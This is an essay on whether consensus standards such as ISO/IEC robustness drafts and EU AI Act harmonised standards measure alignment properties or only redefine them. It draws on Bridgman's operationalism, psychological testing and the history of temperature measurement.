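# Whether consensus standards can make alignment properties measurable or only redefine them

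## How a standard turns a word into a test result

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out what a term means, what a product must do, or how to test it. Plugs, bolts and crash helmets have long had such standards. Committees are now writing them for artificial intelligence, and some cover properties that AI safety researchers also worry about, such as robustness, accuracy and whether people can control a system. Later standards may cover honesty. These are examples of alignment properties, which are features of an AI system's behaviour or dispositions that people want it to have.

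Three organisations matter most here. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, drafts international AI standards, including the common vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989 (2022). CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a European committee formed in June 2021, drafts the AI standards that support EU law (European Commission FAQ). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of leading AI models. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) sets out some of the questions CAISI has yet to answer.

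ISO/IEC gives comparison as one purpose of a shared vocabulary. If everyone uses "robustness" or "safety" in the same way, a buyer can compare the products on the market. The vocabulary's chapter on trustworthiness has eight entries for particular properties, including robustness and controllability but not honesty. Honesty is also missing from the ten subjects on which the European Commission has requested standards, although accuracy, robustness and human oversight are among them.

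These words are easy to understand in ordinary speech. People want an honest AI system to tell them what it takes to be true and not to mislead them, even when a misleading answer would please them more. They want a robust system to keep working properly when conditions turn bad or strange, including in ways nobody foresaw. They want a controllable system to stop or change course when the people responsible for it tell it to, whatever it is doing. But each of these wishes covers an open-ended range of cases, and a laboratory can test only a finite number, so somebody has to choose which ones to include.

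### Two kinds of standard

The English word "standard" covers two different things. A documentary standard is a text in which a recognised body fixes definitions, requirements or test methods. SC 42 and JTC 21 write only documentary standards. A measurement standard is an object, a material or a constant of nature that realises a unit, and people calibrate instruments against it. A one-kilogram reference weight is an example.

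An inspector who tests a shop's scales needs both a written procedure and a reference weight. If the scales pass the procedure but show 1.2 kilos with the one-kilo weight on the pan, the inspector can prove that something is wrong with the procedure.

Robustness has only the written half of a standard. Nobody has defined a unit for it, and no laboratory keeps an AI system of known robustness for checking new tests. The legislators who wrote the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, seem to have noticed that something was missing. *Article 15* requires accuracy and robustness, and it also directs the European Commission to encourage "benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for them, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) authorities.

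### Some terms, and a bathroom scale

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too high. Someone who weighs 70 kilos steps on it five times and reads 73 each time. The scale is reliable, which means that repeated measurements give the same result (the term also covers agreement between different raters or laboratories). But it is wrong about the measurand, which is the quantity the person set out to determine, in this case their body weight. Validity concerns whether the evidence supports what people take a result to mean, and here no evidence supports taking 73 kilos as the person's weight.

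Now suppose the person stepped on the scale to find out whether they are in good health. Health, unlike weight, is a construct, an attribute that people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Anxiety and honesty are also constructs, which people infer from behaviour. Weight is then a proxy, something people measure in place of the property they care about because it is easier to measure. Repairing the scale would correct the three-kilo error, but the reading still wouldn't show whether the person is healthy, since an athlete and a seriously ill person can weigh the same.

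That second problem is one of construct validity, which Keller and colleagues treat as a critical step in evaluating AI. Their example is a claim that a system can reason mathematically, based on a benchmark that recorded its accuracy at answering maths problems. The accuracy figure may be correct and still not measure reasoning. In their judgment, many current evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured.

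An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure people use to test for it. "My weight is whatever this scale shows before breakfast" is an operational definition. Adopting it removes the three-kilo error without repairing the scale, because the reading can no longer be wrong. The error was discoverable because there was a second way to check the weight, using another scale or a reference weight.

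### One word through five steps

A standard takes a word through five steps: definition, test procedure, score, threshold and certificate. Each step involves some things that people settle by agreement and others that they have to find out, and the two should be kept distinct. Robustness is a good example because international work on it is well advanced.

A standard first defines the word. ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report on neural networks (the kind of trained software behind most current AI), defines robustness as a system's capacity to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". This definition is almost entirely a matter of agreement. If the committee had instead defined robustness by the harm a failing system does, no experiment would have shown that choice to be a mistake. Observation could at most provide evidence about how people already use the word. The committee's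 definition fits that usage well, since "any circumstances" is close to what a buyer has in mind, but it is impossible to test.

So the second step, the test procedure, has to narrow it. Under the draft standard that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment, an organisation first defines a domain, the range of inputs it intends the system to handle, and then lists the perturbations, or disturbances, that the system should withstand. One of the draft's examples is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter and a cheap microphone fall inside that domain, while Austrian German falls outside it. A tester may examine either sort of difficulty as long as the documentation makes clear which. Developers can discover unanticipated disturbances by collecting failures from the field, but the organisation has to decide where the domain ends.

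Choosing the test recordings also depends largely on judgment. The 2021 ISO/IEC report says that no general method exists for determining whether a dataset is relevant, and that people often have to judge this themselves.

A standard may also leave part of the test for the provider to define. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, expresses doubt that a standard can prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system, and calls for standards that help providers define suitable metrics for their own products. The committee would then agree on what has to be specified, and the provider would supply much of the detail.

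Once the procedure is fixed, somebody runs the test and gets a score. The ISO/IEC draft describes several methods, including taking the difference between performance in ordinary and disturbed conditions, and counting the percentage of test cases that the system fails. Suppose the German recogniser gets 95 words in 100 right in a quiet room and 88 with a television on in the background (the figures are invented). The drop is seven points. This is the one step where the result depends mainly on observation rather than on a committee's decisions. A second laboratory using the same software and recordings should also find a drop of seven points. If it finds twelve, the test is unreliable.

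Even so, somebody had to choose which number to compute. An average drop of seven points across all speakers could hide a drop of twenty for people with quiet voices, so a tester who reports only the average has made a decision about whose errors count. A recogniser that gets half the words wrong both in a quiet room and next to the television has a drop of zero, so by this score it is more robust than the good recogniser. The definition allows this, since the bad recogniser has maintained its level of performance, but few buyers would call it robust.

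The fourth step is the threshold, the value that separates a pass from a fail. The draft requires the organisation to set it before the assessment, taking into account the task, the context of use and what people already know about such systems. This prevents a company from choosing the pass mark after seeing its score. If the measured drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust along that property". Our recogniser therefore counts as robust with a threshold of ten points but not with a threshold of five, even though the recogniser and the recordings are the same. If doctors are to dictate notes into the system, it would help to know, when choosing the threshold, how many wrong words they catch before a note reaches a pharmacist, but observation alone can't establish how many uncaught errors are too many.

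The 2021 report supports two readings of robustness. It states that a robustness property, when testers assess it statistically, is "defined by one or more thresholds" on some testing data. Taken literally, this is an operational definition, in which having the property means meeting the thresholds. But the report also cautions that existing methods provide only partial indicators of robustness and do not directly assess it as a whole, which makes sense only if robustness is more than those indicators.

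The last step is the certificate, a statement that the product conforms to the standard. Either an outside body or the provider may carry out the assessment. The assessor checks that the documentation exists, that the test took place, and that the score met the threshold. The certificate's consequences depend on law or contract.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems, those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but it does not specify the level. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, the law presumes that a system that conforms to it also meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to the Commission, this presumption of conformity in practice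 shifts the burden of proof from the provider, who would otherwise have to show that the system complies, to any public authority that thinks it does not. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, according to the wording of the law reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*.

No robustness standard has this status yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports only one harmonised standard under the Act, with the rest still in development. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that standard covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. If a company met it in full, a buyer would learn about the company's procedures but nothing directly about how well its speech recogniser handles noise.

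The law lets an authority challenge a system that has a robustness certificate. To succeed, the authority would have to show that the system is less robust than the Act requires even though it passed the test, so it would need some way of recognising robustness other than the test.

### Measured or redefined

Suppose a hospital buys the certified recogniser. The staff wear masks, and the system gets a third of their words wrong. One person concludes that the system was never robust and that the test missed this. Another replies that the system is robust as the standard defines the word, because the standard did not list speech through a mask as a disturbance. They agree about every recording and score, but disagree about what "robust" has meant since the standard was introduced.

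If, after a standard for an alignment property is adopted, someone could still show that a system passes the test but lacks the property, then the people who rely on the standard are claiming to measure something, and their claim might be false. Otherwise, they have redefined the word for that property.

Few people would insist that passing a test guarantees honesty, but admitting this means little unless they can also describe an observation that would count against a certificate, such as a result from a different kind of test, a record of what the system did in use, or evidence from inside the model. A bathroom scale can be checked against a reference weight, which anybody can buy. It is much less obvious how to check whether an AI system is robust, controllable or honest.

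Redefining a word can be useful. People can agree to call "robust" whatever passes a given test, and the label may help them write contracts or compare products. The redefinition becomes a problem when a hospital reads the label and assumes the older meaning.

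## Can a test define the concept it measures?

In the dispute over the hospital's speech recogniser, one side held that "robust" now means whatever the standard's test establishes. Operationalism is the view that every scientific concept gets its meaning from the procedure people use to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave its best-known statement in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), and psychologists built a movement on it in the 1930s. If operationalism is right, saying that a standard merely redefines a word is no criticism, because a definition by test is the only proper kind. Few philosophers now accept operationalism in that form, though several defend milder versions.

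### Bridgman's two lengths

Bridgman studied high-pressure physics at Harvard and reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. All the existing gauges broke down as the pressure rose, so he had to keep devising new ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Operationalism* (2009), Hasok Chang finds it unsurprising that someone with this experience worried about concepts nobody could measure.

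Einstein's theory of relativity also influenced Bridgman. Newton had described an absolute time that flows evenly whatever happens in the world, and physicists assumed that two events either are simultaneous or are not. Einstein asked how anyone could tell. One procedure is to send a flash of light from each event to a point midway between them and see whether the flashes arrive together. Observers moving at different speeds will then disagree about which events are simultaneous, and no further procedure shows one of them to be right. Bridgman thought physicists should have been ready for this. If they had asked themselves how they judged simultaneity, they would have seen, without any new experiment, that it might depend on the observer. He wanted to ensure that physics never needed another such revolution.

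His remedy was to define concepts by operations, the things people do when they measure. "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations," he wrote, and he called the two synonymous. On this view the phrase "absolute time" has no meaning, because nobody can say how to measure it, so even saying that absolute time does not exist is a mistake.

Bridgman's main example was length. A person can measure a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly and counting how many times it fits, and can measure a slow street car the same way after climbing aboard. This is impossible with a cathode-ray particle, so for very fast bodies Einstein used a different procedure. Observers with synchronised clocks stand all along the body's path. Two observers whom the ends of the body pass at the same clock time then measure the distance between their positions with a rod. The two procedures give the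 same result for a body at rest but not for a fast one. By relativity's formula, a street car that measures ten metres to a passenger with a rod would measure eight by Einstein's procedure if it passed at six-tenths of the speed of light. Bridgman concluded that the two procedures define two concepts with the same name.

Bridgman said the same about cases where the numbers agree. A surveyor measures one base line with a tape and calculates the other distances from angles sighted along beams of light, assuming that light travels in straight lines and that ordinary geometry applies. Bridgman called length measured by rod "tactual" and length measured by light "optical", and thought that strictly they should have different names. People use one name because nobody has detected a difference between the results. He accepted this as a practical justification, though better instruments might one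 day reveal a difference. The justification doesn't extend to the distances of stars, where nobody can compare the two methods.

A tester who followed Bridgman would treat robustness to a television and robustness to a face mask as two concepts, at least until someone compared them.

### Intelligence as the tests test it

Some psychologists already thought this way. In 1923, Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* defined intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He started from the observations that people's scores differ a great deal, that a person who repeats a test gets about the same score, and that different tests rank people in roughly the same order. Psychologists could study this pattern without first agreeing on what intelligence really is. Boring did not think the tests captured everything the word "intelligence" suggests. He wished psychologists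 had picked a more technical term, and he meant the definition to hold only until further observation allowed them to extend it.

The public still read the ordinary meaning of the word into the test results, as the hospital did with "robust". US Army tests had put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, and people exclaimed that they were a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that the capacity the tests measure stops growing in adolescence, as height does a few years later, while skill and knowledge continue to accumulate. Some competent army surgeons had scored low. Boring admitted that some psychologists had shared the alarm, so even people who knew the narrow definition didn't always remember it.

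Walter Lippmann had written in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that people easily mistake intelligence tests for something like a foot rule, partly because the tests give numerical results. But people have learned to isolate length wherever it occurs, in a line of soldiers or a heap of bricks, and they can compare a rule with the official standard foot. Under Boring's definition, an intelligence test can be compared only with other intelligence tests.

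Stanley Smith Stevens, a former student of Boring's, turned the idea into a programme in two papers of 1935. He wanted psychologists to define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations. Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, found from the university's archives that Boring had written some of the papers' most striking lines, including the promise of a revolution to end revolutions. The programme appealed to people because psychologists had argued for decades about "sensation" and "consciousness" without being able to observe another person's experience, whereas anyone can watch whether a person presses a button when a tone gets louder. Stevens made this capacity to tell things apart the whole subject of psychology. Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, treated hunger as the time since an animal's last feeding.

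An earlier paper, which Verhaegh also describes, shows how the method could deal with a dispute about words. In 1930 the psychologist H. M. Johnson applied it to Fechner's law:

γ = k · log(β / b)

Here β is the strength of a stimulus, such as a sound, b is the strength of the weakest sound a person can detect, and k is a constant. Psychologists usually took γ to be the intensity of the sensation. If k is 1 and the logarithm is to base ten, a sound ten times as strong as b has a γ of 1, and a sound a hundred times as strong has a γ of 2. Johnson argued that this does not settle whether the second sound feels twice as intense, because γ is defined only by the measurements and the calculation. Anyone who thinks γ also gives the felt intensity has to name another way of measuring felt intensity and compare the two. Otherwise they are asking whether γ equals something they have not defined.

 

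Johnson's argument applies to anyone who says that a test misses "real" robustness. They need to explain how they would find that out.

Operational definitions did not end the quarrels at Harvard, however. B. F. Skinner, a behaviourist, also wanted them for every psychological concept, but he dismissed Stevens's choice of operations because he thought other questions about behaviour were far more important than what people can tell apart. Verhaegh concludes that the Harvard psychologists mostly used Bridgman's ideas to justify the kinds of psychology they already practised. They agreed that a concept needs a public test but disagreed about which test. Similarly, a standards committee that decides to test controllability still has to settle which test to use.

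### Coincidences and mistakes

Procedures can differ in endless ways, so a rule that each procedure defines its own concept produces endless concepts. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) recounts that L. J. Russell raised this problem in 1928. If a ruler and a surveyor's calculation measure different things, their agreement means no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler against their chest both reading 37. The same is true of two rulers, or of one ruler used on two different days. Nobody would have reason to worry, either, if two procedures for "length" gave wildly different results.

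Bridgman had a partial answer. He let people conclude that two procedures measure the same thing if they showed it by comparing results where both procedures work. That is good advice, but it fits badly with his theory of meaning. He asked whether it matters if the observer jumps onto the street car from behind or from in front, and said that experiment must decide. Matching results would show that the way of boarding makes no difference to the length only if both were measurements of the same length. If each way of boarding defined its own concept, the match would be another coincidence.

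Buyers have a practical reason to reject the strict view. If changing the microphone changed the concept, the hospital could learn nothing about the microphones on its own desks from a test in the manufacturer's laboratory.

The philosopher Donald Gillies made a different objection, which Chang discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a procedure defines a concept, it measures that concept automatically, so asking whether it is valid makes no sense. Boring came close to ruling out that question when he answered the complaint that timed tests are unfair to people who work slowly but accurately. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and said slow workers have less of it. But the critics were disputing whether speed is part of intelligence, and defining intelligence by timed tests settles that question in advance.

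Even Bridgman did not always keep to this. Green notes that Bridgman distinguished better operations from worse ones, as people do when they say that a digital watch measures time better than a spring-driven one. Such comparisons seem to assume that both watches measure something that neither defines. An operationalist could reply that "better" only means more consistent, but the faulty bathroom scale was perfectly consistent, and people still want to call it wrong.

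In 1966, Carl Hempel objected that a separate concept for each procedure would break science into fragments, when scientists are looking for a simple, unified theoretical account. They find laws that connect concepts, and as these laws accumulate, they often revise the procedures they started with.

An example in Bridgman's own book supports Hempel's argument. Nobody can lay a rod between two layers of atoms in a crystal, so physicists calculate the distance, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ cm, from X-ray experiments and the wave theory of light. To check the result indirectly, they work out the weight of single atoms from the spacing and the crystal's density. They then use those weights and the dimensions of another crystal containing the same atoms to predict that crystal's density, and compare the prediction with a measurement. Such checks had succeeded with fairly high accuracy, and Bridgman agreed that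 they restored confidence in the result, but he insisted that the concept of length had changed. Hempel's argument suggests that these checks entitle physicists to speak of one quantity.

To unify robustness in this way, testers would need laws that let them predict how many words a speech recogniser will miss when the speaker wears a mask from how many it misses when a television is on. Without such laws, it is safer to follow Bridgman's caution, because using one label for both results suggests more unity than anyone has shown.

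### Bridgman's retreat

Bridgman later gave up his famous claim that concepts are synonymous with operations. In 1938, as Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now said that to know what he meant by a term, one had to know the conditions under which he would use it. Measuring is only one of those uses. He also stressed that operations included calculation and other mental steps. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that if thinking counts as an operation, the demand for operational definitions rules out almost nothing, and if only laboratory procedures count, it rules out too much.

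At a symposium in 1953, Bridgman said he had created a Frankenstein and abhorred the word "operationalism". He had fallen out with Stevens long before. Stevens valued operations because they were public, whereas Bridgman thought each scientist had to do the checking personally, and called this checking as private as his toothache. A certificate would not satisfy Bridgman's requirement, since it is meant to spare the buyer the checking.

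Bridgman's 1927 book already contained a more promising idea, which most of his critics overlooked. Physicists can't observe the stress inside a solid body, but they can infer it through several physically different operations, and Bridgman suggested that this is what people mean when they call such a thing real. He did not grant the electric field the same reality, because he thought it can be detected only through the forces and charges that define it. By this criterion, a robustness score that only one test can produce is weak evidence of an underlying property. Agreement among tests that work in different ways would be stronger evidence.

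### When a new definition is an improvement

The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks most psychologists never held the crude view that a concept is nothing more than the test for it. She told Sutton (2025), in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, that they used operational definitions as tools for studying things they did not yet understand. Her example is implicit memory. Psychologists noticed that people can do poorly on ordinary tests of recall and recognition yet do well on priming tests, which show whether an earlier encounter with something affects a later response. Defining a new kind of memory by its priming tests gave researchers a way to study it without having to believe it was only a priming score, and what they learn may lead them to other tests.

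If a standard's definition is provisional in this sense, the standard does more than redefine the property, because the committee is still investigating the property and may discover that its test was bad. But psychologists can drop a test next year with little effect on anyone else. A manufacturer that has designed a product around a test, and a hospital that has bought the product, are treating the definition as settled.

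Elina Vessonen, another philosopher, defends something closer to Boring's position. She thinks that when nobody knows what produces the scores on an intelligence test, researchers may define intelligence by the test for now. They can still accept that something lies behind the scores. They can study how consistent the scores are, though not yet how accurate, and work towards a concept that does not depend on the test. Rival tests don't have to fragment a science either. For example, two common depression scales give different weight to bodily symptoms, but researchers have worked out which score on one corresponds to remission on the other.

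Vessonen asks researchers to name the measure whenever they state a result, as in "well-being, as questionnaire Q measures it, rises with income". On her view, it is acceptable for a standard merely to redefine a word, as long as the name of the test stays attached. An honest label for the recogniser would be "lost seven points in the television test", not "robust". The story of the fourteen-year-olds shows how easily people forget the qualification.

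Chang's defence starts from the fact that people do much more with a concept than measure it. Potters could make a kiln hotter before they had a thermometer that would survive inside it, so they already had some way of judging a new thermometer's readings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommends operationalism as a discipline for extending concepts. People who apply a word in a new area should connect it to specific procedures there, and check that the procedures fit with each other and with the word's earlier uses. (Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had proposed similar checks for psychological tests in 1955.) An engineer who turns up the background noise, for instance, would distrust a test in which a speech recogniser then made fewer mistakes. For Chang, then, a standard merely redefines a word if its test is no longer connected to the other things people do with that word.

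In 1950 Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, described a method he called explication, in which scientists replace a vague concept with a more exact one. He judged such a redefinition by whether the new concept was similar enough to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. By "fruitful" he meant useful for formulating many general laws.

The difference between a recogniser's scores in quiet and noisy rooms does well on two of these, because it is exact and takes one subtraction. Its similarity to the ordinary idea of robustness is more doubtful, because a recogniser that is equally bad everywhere also scores well. Its fruitfulness depends on facts that a committee can't settle by agreement, such as whether recognisers whose scores drop less in noise also make fewer mistakes in hospitals, or cope better with disturbances the test left out.

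P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. A surgeon who wants to know whether the system will understand her through a mask learns nothing from being told that "robust" has a new definition. Carnap's requirement that the new concept be similar to the old one partly answers this objection, but he did not say how much similarity scientists may give up for exactness, and two committees could reasonably set different limits.

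For Carnap, every explication, the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one, redefines a word. A standard is therefore not flawed just because it redefines an alignment property. The objection that it only redefines the property is fair if the new concept has lost too much of the old meaning, or if nothing of interest follows from a high score. A committee can make a definition exact and simple by drafting it carefully, but it can show that the definition is fruitful only if someone compares the scores with what the systems do outside the test.

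## How temperature became measurable

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers marked their instruments by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another", so nobody could compare readings from different workshops. Agreeing on a procedure could have made the readings comparable, but it would not have shown that the procedure measured temperature. Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists came to have good reasons for calling one thermometer right and another wrong.

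Suppose a maker marks the height of the mercury in melting ice as 0 and its height in boiling water as 100, and divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. A reading of 50 means a temperature halfway between the two only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, the maker would have to heat the mercury to several known temperatures and see how far it rises each time, but he can't know the temperatures without a thermometer. A second mercury thermometer would agree with the first even if mercury expands unevenly. An alcohol thermometer might disagree, but then he couldn't tell which was wrong.

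The coordination problem arises when someone wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. They need a rule, X = f(Y), to calculate one from the other. Finding that rule by experiment would require known values of both X and Y, but their only values of X were calculated from Y by assuming the rule. Unlike an inspector with a reference weight, a tester faces this problem when trying to determine whether a seven-point drop in a speech recogniser's score reflects its robustness.

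### Boiling water

Thermometer makers first needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, lists 22 proposals made between about 1600 and 1771. They include a candle flame, the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

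Testing whether a fixed point is really fixed doesn't require a thermometer. A thermoscope, a tube of fluid with no numbers on it, is enough. It shows which of two things is hotter, but not by how much. If the fluid returns to the same height whenever ice melts, that is evidence that melting ice is always equally hot, even if the fluid expands unevenly.

People first trusted thermoscopes because the fluid usually rose when things felt hotter. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The fluid in a thermoscope stays at the same height throughout the bowl, and people learned to trust it over their hands. Chang calls the attitude behind this the principle of respect, which holds that a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible but may overrule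 it in particular cases.

Boiling water was an obvious but troublesome candidate for a fixed point. In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, Chang (2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s, made by the official instrument maker to George III, that marked two boiling points, one at about 204°F where water "begins to boyle" and another at 212°F where it "boyles vehemently". In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee under the chemist Henry Cavendish to settle the matter.

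The committee could easily deal with some of the variation. Water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure is low, so the committee named a standard pressure. This convention did little harm, because scientists could correct for the difference at other pressures. A committee that fixes the volume of the television in a robustness test also removes a source of variation, but it has no comparable rule for calculating the result at another volume, let alone with a different kind of noise.

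Other variations were harder to explain. Jean-André De Luc, a member of the committee, suspected that dissolved air makes water boil too early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The airless water reached 112.2°C before it exploded into steam. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one. Chang repeated several of these experiments in a chemistry laboratory. He found that the boiling temperature differed by about three degrees between vessels, and that water reached 108 to 109°C after he removed the air.

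Chang notes the irony that scientists used thermometers calibrated on the assumption that water boils at 100°C to show that it often doesn't. They could do so because the makers had marked the 100 on each thermometer under particular conditions, which the experimenters then changed.

Cavendish proposed holding the thermometer in the steam, out of the water. De Luc saw no reason why steam should be steadier than the water it came from, and the two men never agreed on a theory. According to *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, a companion page to Chang's account, the committee recommended steam anyway in 1777 because it gave more stable readings. François Marcet confirmed this 65 years later, when he heated water to over 105°C and found its steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100. In the 1880s John Aitken discovered that steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual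 condensing temperature without turning back to water, which meant that the steam point had seemed so reliable partly because earlier experimenters had not filtered the air.

A standards committee can take some comfort from this. Cavendish's committee adopted a good procedure without knowing why it worked, and others took a century to explain it. But the committee had compared the readings from steam and from water before choosing it.

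### Mercury, alcohol or air

Fixed points set only two marks on the scale, so thermometers with different fluids can agree at 0 and 100 and disagree everywhere else. In figures from Chang's book, reproduced in the NYU slides, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

De Luc thought he could find the true temperature by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees, mixed in an insulated vessel, should reach 50, so the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to 50. He tried many mixtures, using a scale on which water boils at 80. When the calculated temperature was 40, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

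His calculation assumed that warming water by a degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton objected in 1808 that until someone had settled this, mixing water was of little use for finding the true middle temperature. Testing the assumption would again require a thermometer. The theories of the time, most of which treated heat as a fluid, could not settle the question either, because Dalton's implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated and a rival French theory implied that they were cooler.

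In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set the theories of heat aside and asked the easier question of whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. A thing can't have two temperatures at once, so if two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same bath, that type is unreliable. Regnault varied features that ought to make no difference, such as the kind of glass around the mercury, and compared the readings. The table shows some of his results, in degrees Celsius.

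| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Two mercury thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees differed by 6.5 degrees at the top of the range. Regnault then compared thermometers filled with air at different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. He switched from mercury to air for temperatures above 100.

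This was a demanding test of reliability because Regnault deliberately varied the instruments. The equivalent for the speech recogniser would be to play a different television programme at the same volume and see whether the drop is still seven points. A test that fails such a check is a poor measure, whatever robustness is. Passing proves less, since the faulty bathroom scale was reliable too, and Regnault hadn't shown that air expands evenly. Two kinds of thermometer could each have passed his test and still disagreed, and the test would not have shown which was right.

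Regnault's apparatus also depended on mercury thermometers, which he had discredited. He used them to find the temperature of the air in his air thermometer's thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held little air, that mercury's errors were small at the temperatures there, and that Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, however he had arrived at them.

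The physicist Ernst Mach argued later in the century that no fact determines which fluid expands most evenly, because "equal steps of temperature" has no meaning until people choose a fluid. If he was right, thermometry only redefined a word. Tal (2013) replies in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that such views neglect the role of experiment. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is purely a matter of agreement, but scientists had evidence for choosing air over mercury. If a committee had voted for mercury, its thermometers would have given conflicting readings.

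### Kelvin's scale

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale Founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised Regnault's work but still called the air thermometer's scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". The scale depended on the behaviour of one substance, and Thomson wanted a definition that would hold for all of them.

He found one in the theory of steam engines. Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that when heat passes from a hot place to a cold one through a perfect engine, the work it can do depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine contains steam or air. Thomson therefore proposed to define the degree so that a unit of heat dropping by one degree in a perfect engine would do the same work anywhere on the scale.

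Carnot had assumed that all the heat which enters an engine comes out again at the bottom, like water passing over a mill wheel. In 1848 Thomson still thought it "probably impossible" to turn heat into work. James Joule's experiments changed his mind, and in 1854 he published a new definition. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

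An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice would take in about 373 units of heat for every 273 it gave out, and turn the other 100 into work. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, water boils at about 373 and ice melts at about 273.

The old scale didn't become meaningless when its theory fell. In a note of 1881 Thomson gave the formula that converts a temperature t on the second scale to a temperature θ on the first:

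θ = 100 × (log t − log 273) / (log 373 − log 273)

Water at 323 on the second scale, halfway between freezing and boiling, is at 53.9 on the first. As t on the second scale approaches zero, θ on the first falls without limit. Both scales rank temperatures in the same order, and neither depends on a particular substance. Thomson preferred the second for convenience, because it nearly matched existing air thermometers. Even at this stage, people settled part of the definition of temperature by agreement.

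The new definition couldn't be used directly to take a temperature because it relied on a perfect engine, and nobody can build the frictionless pistons and flawless insulation that one would need. Thomson instead used an ideal gas, an imaginary gas whose molecules don't attract each other. He showed that a thermometer filled with it would give the absolute temperature exactly if all the heat the gas absorbed while expanding at a constant temperature became work. Real gases fall slightly short of this. Joule and Thomson measured the shortfall by forcing gas through a narrow opening and recording how much it cooled, since an ideal gas would not cool at all. According to the NYU slides on this part of the book, they found that an air thermometer reads about 0.04 degrees too high at 40°C and 0.41 degrees too low at 300°C.

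Air thermometers had been nearly right all along, by a standard that nobody had when Regnault chose them.

The corrections were also circular, because calculating them required the absolute temperature, and Joule and Thomson had only air thermometers to measure it. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with this by repeating the calculation. They wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is a correction that depends on the temperature T. They first used the air thermometer's reading for T to calculate φ, then used φ to calculate a better T, and used that T to calculate a better φ. This works because φ is small. At 300°C it is about one part in eight thousand, and an error of half a degree in T changes it by about a quarter of one per cent, which shifts the corrected temperature by less than a thousandth of a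 degree.

Until 2019, the definition of the kelvin, the modern unit of temperature, still depended on a property of water, the single temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together. The current definition fixes the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. That number is a convention, but physicists chose it to match their best measurements of the constant, so existing thermometers remained usable.

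### How the circle became harmless

Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and use what they learned to improve or replace the standard. A problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced shows this on a small scale. He wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel's own temperature changed the result. He needed to bring the vessel to the temperature of the mixture beforehand, but that was the temperature he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating the process, which reduces the error each time.

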